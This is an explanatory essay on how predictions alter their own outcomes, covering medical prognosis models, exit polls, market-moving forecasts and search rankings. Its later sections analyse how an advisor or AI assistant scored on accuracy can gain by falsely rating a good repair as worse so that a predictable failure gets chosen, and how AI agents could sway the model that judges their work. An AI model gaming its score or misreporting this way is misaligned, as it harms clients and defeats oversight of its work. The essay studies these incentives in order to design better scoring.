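A prediction can harm patients even if nobody rewards it for influencing outcomes, and its accuracy may then improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving radiotherapy for advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model learned from records of patients who had all received radiotherapy, and it correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond best to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit.

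The example has no numbers, so the table uses invented ones to show the effect. Suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour and that radiotherapy doesn't help patients with slow-growing tumours live longer. The last row of the table gives the *AUC*, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

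| | All patients treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One in ten patients dies who would otherwise have lived, and the model becomes better at telling survivors from non-survivors. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Conversely, when a model directs effective treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it even though it was helping patients.

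A calibration check would reveal the harm at first, because the model still predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20 percent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting with one yes/no patient characteristic and one treatment that either everyone or no one received in the past. If a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after doctors begin to use it, it has changed treatment only for patients in whom the treatment doesn't affect the outcome being predicted. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

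That conclusion is too strong if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome. In the example, the hospital could have stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 percent, the model would have remained calibrated, and half the patients would have avoided the side effects. Like carrying an umbrella, this decision helps people without changing the predicted outcome. The theorem does show that a model can't improve the predicted outcome itself and still match it as well as before.

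Retraining would remove the warning sign. A model that learned from the new records would predict that 20 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and 20 percent would. This prediction is a fixed point that is both accurate and harmful. The new records contain no treated patients to show that survival could be 40 percent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a hospital denies patients an artificial lung if a model puts their chance of survival below 10 percent. If the technology improves, nobody finds out that these patients could now benefit.

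Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial that gives only some caregivers access to the model and compares patient outcomes between the two groups. Such a trial directly measures the effect of using the model.

### Results published before the polls close

An election forecast can reach voters while they are still deciding how to vote. *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* cites a 1994 finding by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar that television reports of polls moved voters towards the leading candidate. Over a whole campaign, though, the effect of polls is hard to separate from the effect of everything else voters hear.

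Exit polls and early results allow a sharper comparison, because they appear at a known moment near the end of voting. Some French overseas territories used to vote after the result from mainland France was public, until a reform changed the timing. In a 2015 study, Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared elections there before and after the reform. They concluded that knowing the result reduced turnout and drew those who did vote towards the expected winner. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed voting in those territories at the same time, and it comes from only a few places, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other elections.

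How easily a prediction can change its outcome also depends on exactly what it predicts. In the French case, most of the country had already voted, so the late voters could hardly change the national winner, however strongly they reacted. A prediction of turnout in their own territory could have changed its outcome much more easily.

The timing of a prediction limits its effect on the outcome. In a hypothetical election with a million voters, a broadcaster publishes an exit poll when 80 percent have voted. If the poll persuades 3 percent of the remaining 200,000 to switch from the trailing candidate to the leader, those 6,000 votes raise the leader's share by 0.6 percentage points and the margin by 1.2. If the poll appears when 95 percent have voted, the same reaction changes the margin by only 0.3 points. Either shift slightly affects a forecast of the vote shares, but it affects a forecast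 of the winner only if the race is closer than the change in the margin.

Holding back the exit poll until voting ends prevents it from influencing the count. It is then useless to voters, but campaign staff can still use it to decide which speech to prepare, and that choice cannot change the result.

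## Financial forecasts that move the prices they forecast

A trader who reads a forecast can buy as many shares as they can afford, while a voter who hears an exit poll can change only one vote. The share price depends on what all the traders do. Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can see how fast people react to a published forecast and how much of the reaction lasts.

### From a forecast to a price

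Suppose an analyst says on television that a company's shares, now trading at $100, are worth $103. Some viewers place orders from their phones, and trading programs that scan the news may order sooner. Sellers are offering 2,000 shares at $100.00, 3,000 at $100.10 and 5,000 at $100.25. Buyers who want 10,000 shares at once take the cheapest first and pay $100.25 for the last 5,000. Other sellers notice the rush, suspect that the buyers know something, and raise their prices.

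Part of the rise may reflect information, if the analyst has worked out something about the company that the price did not yet include. The rest is *price pressure*, the effect of the buying itself, which would occur even if the analyst had picked the company at random. This afternoon's purchases usually don't change what a company will earn, so this part of the rise should eventually reverse. At a time T after publication,

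price change = information + pressure remaining at T + unrelated news.

If a price rises from $100 to $103 by the close, with $1 of the rise due to information and $2 to temporary pressure, a forecast of $103 is exactly right at the close but $2 too high once the pressure has gone. A score taken at the close rewards the forecaster for the effect of the pressure as well as for the information.

A forecast can also influence the price by revealing accurate information. If an analyst discovers that the company's shares are worth $103, saying so brings the rise forward. Without the broadcast, the price might have stayed at $100 until the next earnings report. A reversal therefore helps to show whether a forecast pushed the price away from the company's value, but not whether the forecast changed the price.

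The reward for influence also depends on what the operator scores. Suppose the current price is $100 and traders give a forecast F a weight of w, so that the closing price averages 100 + w(F − 100). With w = 0.6, a forecast of $103 raises the average closing price to $101.80, which is $1.20 below the forecast. Under a squared-error score, the best forecast is $100 for any weight below 1, unless publication also makes the price less variable. An analyst who knew that the company was worth $103 would therefore score best by forecasting $100. But if the forecast is scored only on whether the price rises, pushing the price up further still improves the score.

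### Reactions within a minute and within two days

The fastest measured reactions come from stock reports on live television. Busse and Green (2002), in *Market efficiency in real time*, studied two CNBC segments that reported analysts' views of individual stocks while the market was open. Prices responded within seconds of the first mention, and the response to positive reports was complete within one minute. Trading intensity doubled during that minute, with more purchases after positive reports and more sales after negative ones. Traders who acted within 15 seconds made small but significant profits, according to Alpha Architect's summary, *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011).

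A five-minute scoring window would have included the whole reaction to a positive report. But a fast reaction doesn't show that the reports contained information, because traders can respond just as quickly to purchases they expect others to make.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s monthly "Dartboard" column published analysts' stock picks alongside stocks chosen at random. In *The "Dartboard" Column*, Barber and Loeffler (1993) found that the analysts' picks had average *abnormal returns* (gains beyond what one would expect given the rest of the market) of 4 percent over the two days following publication, and that trading volume was about double its normal level. *The Performance of Stocks* (Liang, Ramchander and Sharma, 1995) also found abnormal returns for the analysts' picks on the day of publication and the day after.

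Part of the 4 percent disappeared within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that the rise came partly from naive buying and partly from information in the analysts' recommendations. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the part of the rise that lasted is only an estimate of the information's effect, since some buying pressure can last longer than 25 days.

### A television show with a price effect of 3 percent

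The most detailed evidence comes from *Mad Money*, a CNBC programme in which the former hedge fund manager Jim Cramer recommends stocks. It aired at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange had closed. In *Market Madness?*, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009) collected 391 of his first-time "buy" recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006. For 331 of them, they could measure the price change from the last close before the show to the next morning's open, and they compared it with the change for companies of similar size and valuation.

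The average abnormal gain was 3.38 percent, or about $56 million in added market value per company. The gain was 6.69 percent for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67 percent for the largest fifth. The average effect is large for any forecast, and the show's six o'clock broadcast averaged only about 213,000 viewers.

Several details suggest that the broadcast caused the rise. Prices in after-hours trading rose between six and seven o'clock, while the show was on, but did not react during the taping earlier in the day, when the crew already knew the picks. The rise was over 0.8 percentage points larger for a typical increase in the number of high-income households watching, while the number of low-income viewers made no measurable difference. When Cramer recommended several stocks in detail on the same evening, each rose less, presumably because viewers had to divide their money.

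Cramer might also have been picking companies that were already in the news, and that news could have moved their prices. Engelberg and colleagues separated the companies that had other news within a day of the show from those that had none. The table shows their average abnormal returns over different periods. The last column, the difference between the first two, approximates the return for someone who bought after the initial rise.

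| | Initial rise | Total after 50 trading days | Change after the initial rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other news | +3.8% | +1.1% | −2.7 points |
| Other news | +2.0% | +2.7% | +0.7 points |

About 70 percent of the initial rise disappeared when the recommendation was the only news, but the rise lasted and grew slightly when there was other news. This is what one would expect if recommendations mainly created price pressure and news mainly provided information. In a broader study of public news, Tetlock also found that price movements reversed less when news accompanied them, especially for small companies.

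The table also shows that the start of the scoring window matters as much as the end. The average no-news pick was a modest success when measured from the close before the show, but a failure when measured from after the initial rise. Engelberg and colleagues found little evidence that Cramer could pick good stocks. Buying the no-news picks a day late and holding them for 50 trading days lost about 1.1 percent a month after adjusting for risk.

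If the daily returns of such stocks relative to similar companies, including overnight moves, have a standard deviation of 3 percent, a push of 3.8 percent would make a gain by the next morning about 90 percent likely. A forecaster who published that probability would average 0.82 points on the quadratic score, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. After 50 trading days, the push would have shrunk to 1.1 percent, while the standard deviation would have grown to about 21 percent. The chance of a gain would then be about 52 percent and the expected score about 0.501.

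A longer window would therefore remove nearly all the benefit here. But after 50 days of unrelated price movements, nobody could tell from one stock how much of the original rise came from price pressure. With 300 independent recommendations, the standard error of the average would be about 1.2 percentage points, just small enough to detect a reversal of 2.7 points.

*Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2012), the published version of the study, describes a reversal over the next few months that was strongest among small, rarely traded stocks. Cramer's "sell" recommendations had only weak effects. One likely reason is that any viewer with money can buy a stock, but most can easily sell only stocks they already own.

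Opening prices may be a particularly bad basis for scoring forecasts. *Overnight Returns and Firm-Specific Investor Sentiment* (Aboody et al., 2018) describes earlier research showing that individual investors often place orders outside working hours, to be carried out when the market opens. After a day when a stock attracts attention, their buying raises its next opening price, and the rise reverses during the trading day. An operator who scored forecasts at the close instead of the open would remove some of this pressure from the score.

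### When the price keeps moving the same way

Brokerage analysts' ratings can produce the opposite pattern. Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, examined new buy and sell recommendations from major American firms. Prices moved sharply at once, although few of the recommendations coincided with public news or revealed previously unavailable facts. Prices then kept moving in the same direction, rising briefly by another 2.4 percent on average after buy recommendations and falling by another 9.1 percent over six months after sell recommendations.

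If the later movement reflects information that other investors absorbed slowly, scoring early gives these analysts too little credit, whereas it would give Cramer too much. Scoring later helps in both cases, but no single correction to the first day's price would work for both.

In newer estimates, prices move much less after the first reaction. Oya Altınkılıç and colleagues reported in 2016 that the average drift after rating changes was no longer distinguishable from zero from 2003 to 2010, as high-speed trading spread. Another estimate, limited to rating changes that visibly moved the price, puts the drift over the next two and a half hours at 0.18 percent upward after upgrades and 0.44 percent downward after downgrades. The typical rating change probably has a smaller effect.

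Altınkılıç and Robert Hansen had already raised a more basic objection in 2009. Analysts often change a rating just after important news about the company, so researchers who use daily price changes can mistake the market's reaction to the news for a reaction to the rating. The *Mad Money* comparison is stronger evidence than a daily price change after a rating because it uses the exact broadcast time and a separate group of companies without news.

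### Granville in 1981 and Kaufman in 1982

Some forecasts have coincided with moves in the whole market. Joseph Granville published a market newsletter and ran a paid early-warning service. On the evening of January 6, 1981, his staff told the service's subscribers to sell everything. The next day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 2.4 percent, from 1,004.69 to 980.89, on then-record trading volume.

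The timing and volume make it likely that Granville contributed, but investors had other reasons to sell. The index had only just climbed back above 1,000, a level it had repeatedly failed to hold, and banks' benchmark lending rates were around 20 percent.

The Dow's later movements are consistent with either view. By late April, it had risen to 1,024, above its level before the warning, as one would expect if the January fall had been price pressure. It then fell to 777 by August 1982, which makes Granville look well informed. If the index moved by about 1 percent on a typical day, a rise of 4.4 percent between January 7 and late April was well within its normal range. Researchers can distinguish price pressure from information with several hundred recommendations, but not with one episode.

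Granville's influence was also unreliable. In September 1981, he predicted another steep fall, and stock markets in Tokyo and London dropped heavily on Monday, September 28. In New York, however, the Dow rose by about 2 percent.

Henry Kaufman, chief economist of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, had spent years predicting high interest rates. On August 17, 1982, he forecast that rates would fall. The Dow rose 38.81 points that day to 831.24, a 4.9 percent gain and its largest in points up to then. By the end of the year it was above 1,000.

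The lasting rise shows that the August 17 jump was more than a brief rush of buying. But the Federal Reserve had been cutting the rate at which it lends to banks since July, and the Dow had already begun to recover from its low on August 12. Kaufman may have given investors new information, drawn their attention to public information, or changed his mind at about the same time they did.

Kaufman predicted interest rates, so the jump in the Dow would not have improved the forecast's accuracy score. His readers could have influenced rates by buying bonds, which would have raised bond prices and lowered yields. But the Federal Reserve's decisions over the next year would have affected rates far more than one day's buying.

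### The Citrini scenario

A more recent case involved a scenario rather than a strict forecast. On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, after AI had caused an economic crisis. Its writers described it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction" (quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) summarises the imagined chain of events: AI replaces workers, who then spend less, so companies lose revenue and replace more workers.

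On Monday, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 1 percent and the Dow fell 1.7 percent. The Edge Singapore reported that American Express and the delivery company DoorDash each lost more than 6.5 percent, and a fund of software companies lost 4.8 percent. Semafor noted that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the scenario described.

At least two other things could explain the fall in stocks: new tariffs and announcements by the AI company Anthropic. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, began with President Trump's announcement on Saturday that he would raise a new tariff on imports from 10 to 15 percent, and did not mention Citrini. Anthropic had also released a tool that finds security flaws in software, which hurt cybersecurity stocks. That Monday, Anthropic said that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in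 COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and IBM's stock fell 13 percent, its worst day since 2000.

The timing of the fall doesn't favour the essay as its cause. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell. Investors who had read the essay on Sunday could have sold at the opening bell, but the essay spread through sharing, so many may not have read it until later that morning. The timing also counts against the tariff announcement, which was public before trading began.

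The differences between companies are better evidence than the indexes. A tariff on imports doesn't obviously explain why a delivery app and a credit card company did so much worse than the market. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reported share price falls at several companies the essay mentioned, but cautioned that the essay was not the sole cause. But Citrini had presumably chosen companies that investors already considered vulnerable to AI, and some might have fallen that day anyway.

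The next day, the S&P 500 recovered nearly three quarters of its loss, Fortune (2026) reported. This may not have been simply a reversal, because the rebound coincided with a large chip deal between AMD and Meta and with an Anthropic event that eased some investors' fears. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), Capital One rallied while American Express and Mastercard fell further, even though all three had been among the hardest-hit stocks on Monday. If the essay had simply caused a burst of selling that then faded, all three would probably have recovered.

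Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal later that week. Fortune quoted its evidence that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, which contradicted the essay's account of a collapse in those jobs. Rebuttals like this can help return a price to the company's value by giving other investors a reason to buy.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines the same days and attributes the falls to Anthropic's announcements. It compares 24 companies with a benchmark of seven large software and infrastructure firms from February 23 to 25. Relative to the benchmark, the eight companies that earn money from maintaining or modernising old systems lost 6.4 percent, and the sixteen financial companies that may depend on such systems lost 2.6 percent.

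These figures can't separate Anthropic's effect from Citrini's, because the period includes the Monday on which both were in the news. The sixteen financial companies include American Express and Capital One. The paper's reasoning also suggests that these companies might benefit from cheaper modernisation, so their fall fits Citrini's scenario at least as well as it fits Anthropic's news. The benchmark includes firms such as Salesforce, which investors also feared AI would harm, so the total effect of AI news that week could have been larger than the estimates.

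In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the essay to the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that some listeners took for news. He said only that the essay may have played a role in the Dow's fall, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

On November 4, the day after the American midterm elections, Citrini announced a complete overhaul of its model portfolio in *State of the Themes* (2026), an article for paying subscribers. The next day, MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026) reported that South Korea's main index had fallen by 5 percent, with chip makers among the stocks that fell, while Hong Kong's had risen by 3.6 percent. The moves matched Citrini's advice to look beyond AI stocks. But the Democrats' election victory had just raised doubts about data centre construction,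 so they are weaker evidence that Citrini influenced prices than the falls in February are.

### When selling pressure changes the company

Waiting for a reversal works only if price pressure leaves the company's value unchanged. James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, has described how a fall in share prices could affect that value. In an October interview reported by Long Yue on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he said that large technology companies used to pay for AI data centres out of their own profits. At that time, a fall in share prices could make chip makers look cheaper without reducing their sales. He argued that nearly all additional investment now comes from selling shares or borrowing, so a change in market mood can cut off that funding.

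If he is right, a pessimistic forecast could lead investors to sell, so that AI companies raise less money and order fewer chips, and chip makers earn less. The price would then stay low, and someone who looked only for a reversal would conclude that the forecaster had been well informed. As with a bank run, a longer scoring window would make this kind of influence more effective.

Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, publish some of the most hostile forecasts. In a 2020 study, the legal scholar Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. On average, prices fell and then rebounded sharply, which suggests that much of the fall came from selling pressure. This doesn't show that short sellers in general are usually wrong, since those who publish under their own names have reputations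 to protect.

Direct evidence on forecasts written by AI is scarcer. Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news, so some investors seem to trade on its answers. This doesn't show that a particular AI forecast moved a price towards the predicted value. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* warns that AI could speed up market reactions and that many firms may rely on the same few models. If thousands of investors asked the same model about the same stock, their orders could arrive together, much as the orders of Cramer's viewers did.

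### Predictions that defeat themselves, and traders who ignore them

The legal scholar Saul Levmore argued in 2026 that a famous investor's predictions can be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. His main example is Warren Buffett, whose company, Berkshire Hathaway, has beaten the stock market over many years. When Buffett buys a stock, other investors buy it too and the price rises. If he was wrong about the company, the price falls again when the company reports weak earnings.

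Levmore thinks it can be rational to follow Buffett even after the price has risen. If Buffett's purchases raise a stock from $30 to $33, his choice is still a reason to buy at $33, because he could have bought many other companies and probably expected a gain of more than 10 percent from this one.

The self-defeating part concerns *private equity*, in which firms invest in companies that are not publicly traded. If Buffett calls it overvalued and investors withdraw their money, private equity firms have less to invest, so they keep only their best opportunities, and their average return rises. His prediction of poor returns then looks wrong, and his reputation suffers, even if returns would have been poor had he said nothing.

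The two effects occur at different times and in different quantities, so a score based on first-week prices would count the prediction as a success, while one based on returns over the next five years might count it as a failure. The same thing can happen with ordinary shares. If a share will be worth $110 in a year, someone who buys it at $100 earns 10 percent. If a gloomy forecast lowers today's price to $95 without affecting the company, a new buyer earns about 16 percent.

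Levmore admits that his argument is hard to test. Private equity returns have fallen in recent years, but he offers several other explanations and says it would be a mistake to call the decline an example of self-defeat. He expects the effect to disappear when the same investor makes many predictions, because traders would learn to anticipate both the first move and the reversal.

A stronger objection comes from the *efficient-market hypothesis*, which holds that prices already reflect public information. If a forecast adds nothing new, informed traders should sell to anyone who buys because of it, so the price should hardly move. Cramer's largest companies gained only 0.67 percent, which is fairly close to this.

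Traders tried to correct the prices of the smallest companies but did not succeed quickly. On the day after a recommendation, short sales rose from 2.5 to 4.2 per thousand shares outstanding. Engelberg and colleagues also found that borrowing shares became more expensive, especially for the stocks that had risen most. A short seller also risks a loss if the price rises further before it falls, and prices rose more in stocks whose movements were harder to predict. The pattern persisted even though *Mad Money* aired every weekday, which gave traders many chances to learn it.

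The objection is also weaker when the forecaster is usually right. Suppose that 60 percent of a predictor's forecasts contain information and traders can't tell which ones. They could reasonably move the price 60 percent of the way towards every forecast, including those that contain no information. Traders can ignore a forecaster known to be guessing, but a highly accurate AI system would move prices even when it was mistaken. Scoring its forecasts the same afternoon could therefore count some of those mistakes as successes.

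## Recommendations that bring about their own success

A forecaster tells people what will happen and leaves them to decide what to do, while an advisor, whether a person or a program, helps choose the action and is then judged on the results. Clients want advice to affect their choices, so this influence is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the scoring rewards the advisor for something other than choosing well.

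Advisors can be scored on success or on accuracy. A *success score* counts good results, such as a click, a purchase or an accepted suggestion. An *accuracy score* compares a conditional prediction, "if you do A, the result will be X", with what happened after the client did A.

### Sales that the recommendation caused

In an invented example, a shopping assistant can recommend one of two products to each customer, and its operator counts a sale within the hour as a success.

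| | Coffee filters | Milk frother |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per 100 customers without a recommendation | 50 | 5 |
| Sales per 100 customers with a recommendation | 55 | 30 |
| Additional sales caused by the recommendation | 5 | 25 |
| Additional products kept after a month | 4.5 | 2.5 |

On a plain success score, the filters beat the frother by 55 to 30, even though 50 of those 55 customers would have bought the filters anyway. The operator could correct for this by withholding the recommendation from some customers at random and counting only the difference it makes to sales. The frother then wins by 25 to 5. But the corrected score measures influence, so an assistant that maximised it would recommend whatever customers were easiest to persuade to buy.

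The filters would come out ahead again if they were scored after a month and only on the additional products that customers kept. The longer scoring window helps here because customers return products they regret buying.

### How many clicks come from the position

A search engine recommends pages by the order in which it lists them. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced a measure of how far a platform can steer its users in this way. *Performative power* is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by switching from its current action to one of the alternatives open to it:

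PP = maxₐ average over users of E|z(a₀) − z(a)|.

Here a₀ is the current action, such as today's ranking, a is an alternative ranking, and z is the behaviour of interest, for example 1 if the user clicks a certain result and 0 if not. Testing a few alternatives gives a lower bound, because an untested ranking might change the behaviour more.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated such a bound without Google's cooperation. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. The extension chose a random arrangement for each search and kept it if the user reloaded the page. Over five months, 85 participants made 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

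The result that Google ranked first received 43 percent of clicks in its usual position, 24 percent when swapped with the second result, and about 16 percent when swapped with the third. The power to steer clicks on that result is therefore at least 0.27 clicks per search. This lower bound is much smaller for search advertisements, which people rarely click. *Performative Power* derives the bound for advertisements from an earlier study of advertising data, in which the top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing than the second slot, an increase of 21 percent.

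Whichever of the top three results the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A platform could have predicted that any one of the three would be the most popular, listed it first, and been right. Google's original order was not arbitrary, though, because its own first choice drew more clicks in first place than either of the other two did when listed first.

Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the result Google ranked first got about two thirds fewer clicks when it appeared one place lower with these elements shown than when it came first with them hidden. Such effects matter in competition law. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

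The researchers knew the participants or contacted them personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. The experiment measured only the immediate response, not the loss of trust that might follow if a search engine ranked poor pages first for months.

A platform paid for clicks on Google's first result would keep that result on top, but a platform scored on how accurately it predicted whether users click it would do better to move it down. Clicks on a result in third place are rarer and therefore easier to predict. On the quadratic scale used earlier, an honest forecast of 43 percent has an expected score of 0.51, while an honest forecast of 16 percent has an expected score of 0.73.

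### False popularity that became real

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the effect of position gives a lower bound on performative power if one user's clicks do not influence another's. Many sites break this condition by displaying votes or sales. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes a feedback loop on sites that rank posts by votes, in which a well-rated post moves up the page, more people see it, and it collects more votes.

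In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested how false download counts affected songs' later popularity. On their website, 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands, and see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. Partway through, the researchers inverted the ranking, giving the least popular song the download count of the most popular one, and so on. Real downloads then added to the false counts.

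For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered their positions in the long run, so the ranking did not stay fully inverted. Popularity also became a poorer guide to how much listeners liked a song, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. A band scored on its own downloads could therefore have gained from a false ranking that reduced total downloads on the website.

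*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed data from 14,000 users of an experimental music market, splitting each download into two decisions, whether to try a song and whether to keep it. Popularity affected only the decision to try a song, and once people had listened, they seemed to judge for themselves. The operator of such a market could therefore measure a song more fairly by counting downloads per listener instead of total downloads, although popular songs might still attract a different kind of listener.

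*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for recoveries like those of the best songs. If enough people ignore the ranking and choose what they think is best, their choices give later visitors a reason to do the same, and the better option can eventually take the lead. A score taken in the first days would miss this correction, and for most songs in the experiment, no full correction occurred.

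A much smaller push can also have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where readers vote on comments. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments one false up-vote, one false down-vote or no vote. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

The false up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. Most of the initial advantage remained, so waiting for the final rating would not have removed it from the score. For reasons nobody has explained well, the effect appeared for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news.

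False down-votes did not have the same effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that they attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, as if readers were correcting an injustice. The comments ended up with slightly higher ratings than untouched ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. An advisor who predicted that a comment would fail could not have relied on false down-votes to make the prediction come true.

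### An accurate advisor that recommends the worse repair

Scoring the advisor on accuracy instead of success might seem to solve these problems, because the advisor then gains nothing from a sale or click in itself. Conditional predictions also appear to remove influence by report, since the client's reaction no longer changes the predicted quantity.

But the client takes only one of the actions. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not produce honest reports here, because no one observes the outcomes of the other actions. The advisor can gain by influencing which prediction gets tested.

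Suppose a factory manager's machine has stopped. Repair A would get it running by evening with probability 0.6, and repair B with probability 0.05. The manager wants the machine to run and chooses whichever repair the advisor rates higher. That evening, the operator applies the quadratic score to the advisor's prediction for the chosen repair.

After honest reports, the manager chooses A. The advisor's expected score is

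1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52.

An honest prediction for B would have an expected score of

1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.905,

because B almost always fails and is therefore easy to predict. To collect the higher score, the advisor only has to make A look worse than B.

| Reported chance for A | Reported chance for B | Repair chosen | True chance of success | Advisor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
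| 60% | 5% | A | 60% | 0.520 |
| 4% | 5% | B | 5% | 0.905 |

The false report lowers the manager's chance of a working repair by 55 percentage points, without any penalty to the advisor. In the crowdfunding example, the predictor had to accept some error in its published forecast to influence the outcome, but here the published forecast for B is exactly right. Over a thousand such cases, repairs rated at 5 percent would work about 5 percent of the time. The false statement about A would not appear in the records as an error, because nobody tried A.

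The advisor's interests can conflict with the manager's even when the two repairs' chances of success are closer than this. If B had a 5 percent chance of success, the advisor would score higher by steering the manager away from any repair whose chance was between 5 and 95 percent. Their interests coincide only if the better repair is also the more predictable one. For example, if A had a 97 percent chance of success, its expected score would be about 0.94 and the advisor would recommend it.

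A shorter scoring window doesn't prevent this, because the steering is complete as soon as the manager chooses. It can even make the advice worse. If A needs a part that arrives tomorrow, an honest prediction for this evening gives A almost no chance, so the manager has no reason to choose it.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a client who asks one expert for the probable results of each action and always takes the action with the most attractive prediction. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, they showed that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure both that the client takes the best action and that the expert does best only by describing that action honestly.

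A scoring rule is *symmetric* if relabelling the actions and outcomes doesn't change the scores. For a yes/no result, a symmetric rule gives honest forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent the same expected score. If the rule is also strictly proper, it rewards certainty, so the advisor always expects a higher score from an action that is almost certain to fail than from one with a 60 percent chance of success.

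Othman and Sandholm give an example that uses the logarithmic score and two actions, the first of which succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If the expert reports honestly, the client takes the first action, and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If the expert claims that the first action would succeed only 20 percent of the time, the client takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

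The result assumes a single advisor who cares only about the expected score and a client who never chooses at random. Letting advisors compete or making the choice partly random can restore honesty, though with drawbacks. The result also assumes that the client learns only the outcome of the action taken. If the manager had two identical broken machines and tried one repair on each, both predictions could be scored, and the false report about A would lower the advisor's score.

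Making the score asymmetric also helps, as the factory example shows. Suppose the operator adds one point to the quadratic score when the machine runs and subtracts one when it doesn't. The expected score for an honest prediction becomes 2q², where q is the repair's chance of success. That is 0.72 for A and 0.005 for B, so the advisor now scores best by getting A chosen and reporting its chance of success correctly.

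The drawback is that the accuracy score now partly measures success. At a forecast of 60 percent, the advisor scores 2.4 points more if the machine works than if it is broken, up from 0.4. An advisor who could affect how the evening inspection was recorded would have six times as much reason to do so.

The operator must also decide in advance which results are better, which is easy when the recommendation concerns a machine but hard when it concerns a career or a medical treatment. *Joint Scoring Rules* mentions a related proposal from 2020, in which the expert chooses the action and is rewarded in proportion to how good the result is for the client. The paper warns that this can fail if the result changes what the client wants or how honestly the client can report it.

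Human advisors often have another reason to distort their reports, such as a commission. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who care directly about which decision the client makes. The manager's advisor had no such interest, so the accuracy score alone created the conflict.

### Assistants that choose, act and report

An AI assistant may carry out its own suggestion, for example by placing an order that the customer has authorised in advance. A score for completed purchases would then measure little more than whether the assistant placed the order. Under an accuracy score, an assistant allowed to choose the repair would not even need to make the false report. It could choose B, truthfully predict a 5 percent chance of success and receive its 0.905 points.

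The assistant may also help produce the evidence for its own success. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers a marketplace where AI agents compete to move a company's software to a new system. Each agent submits a report with a plan and predictions. In the simplest design, one language model reads the reports and picks an agent, then later decides whether the work succeeded and sets the payment. A persuasive report could win the job and influence the model's judgement of the finished work.

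Della Penna separates these two kinds of influence. The report is supposed to affect the choice of agent, but it should affect the verdict that determines that agent's pay only through the work itself. The verdict can come from hidden tests, a later audit or people who have not read the report.

Separation is rarely perfect, so Della Penna calculates how much influence on the verdict a payment scheme can tolerate. Honest advice remains the best policy whenever

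γ > D + 2Lε.

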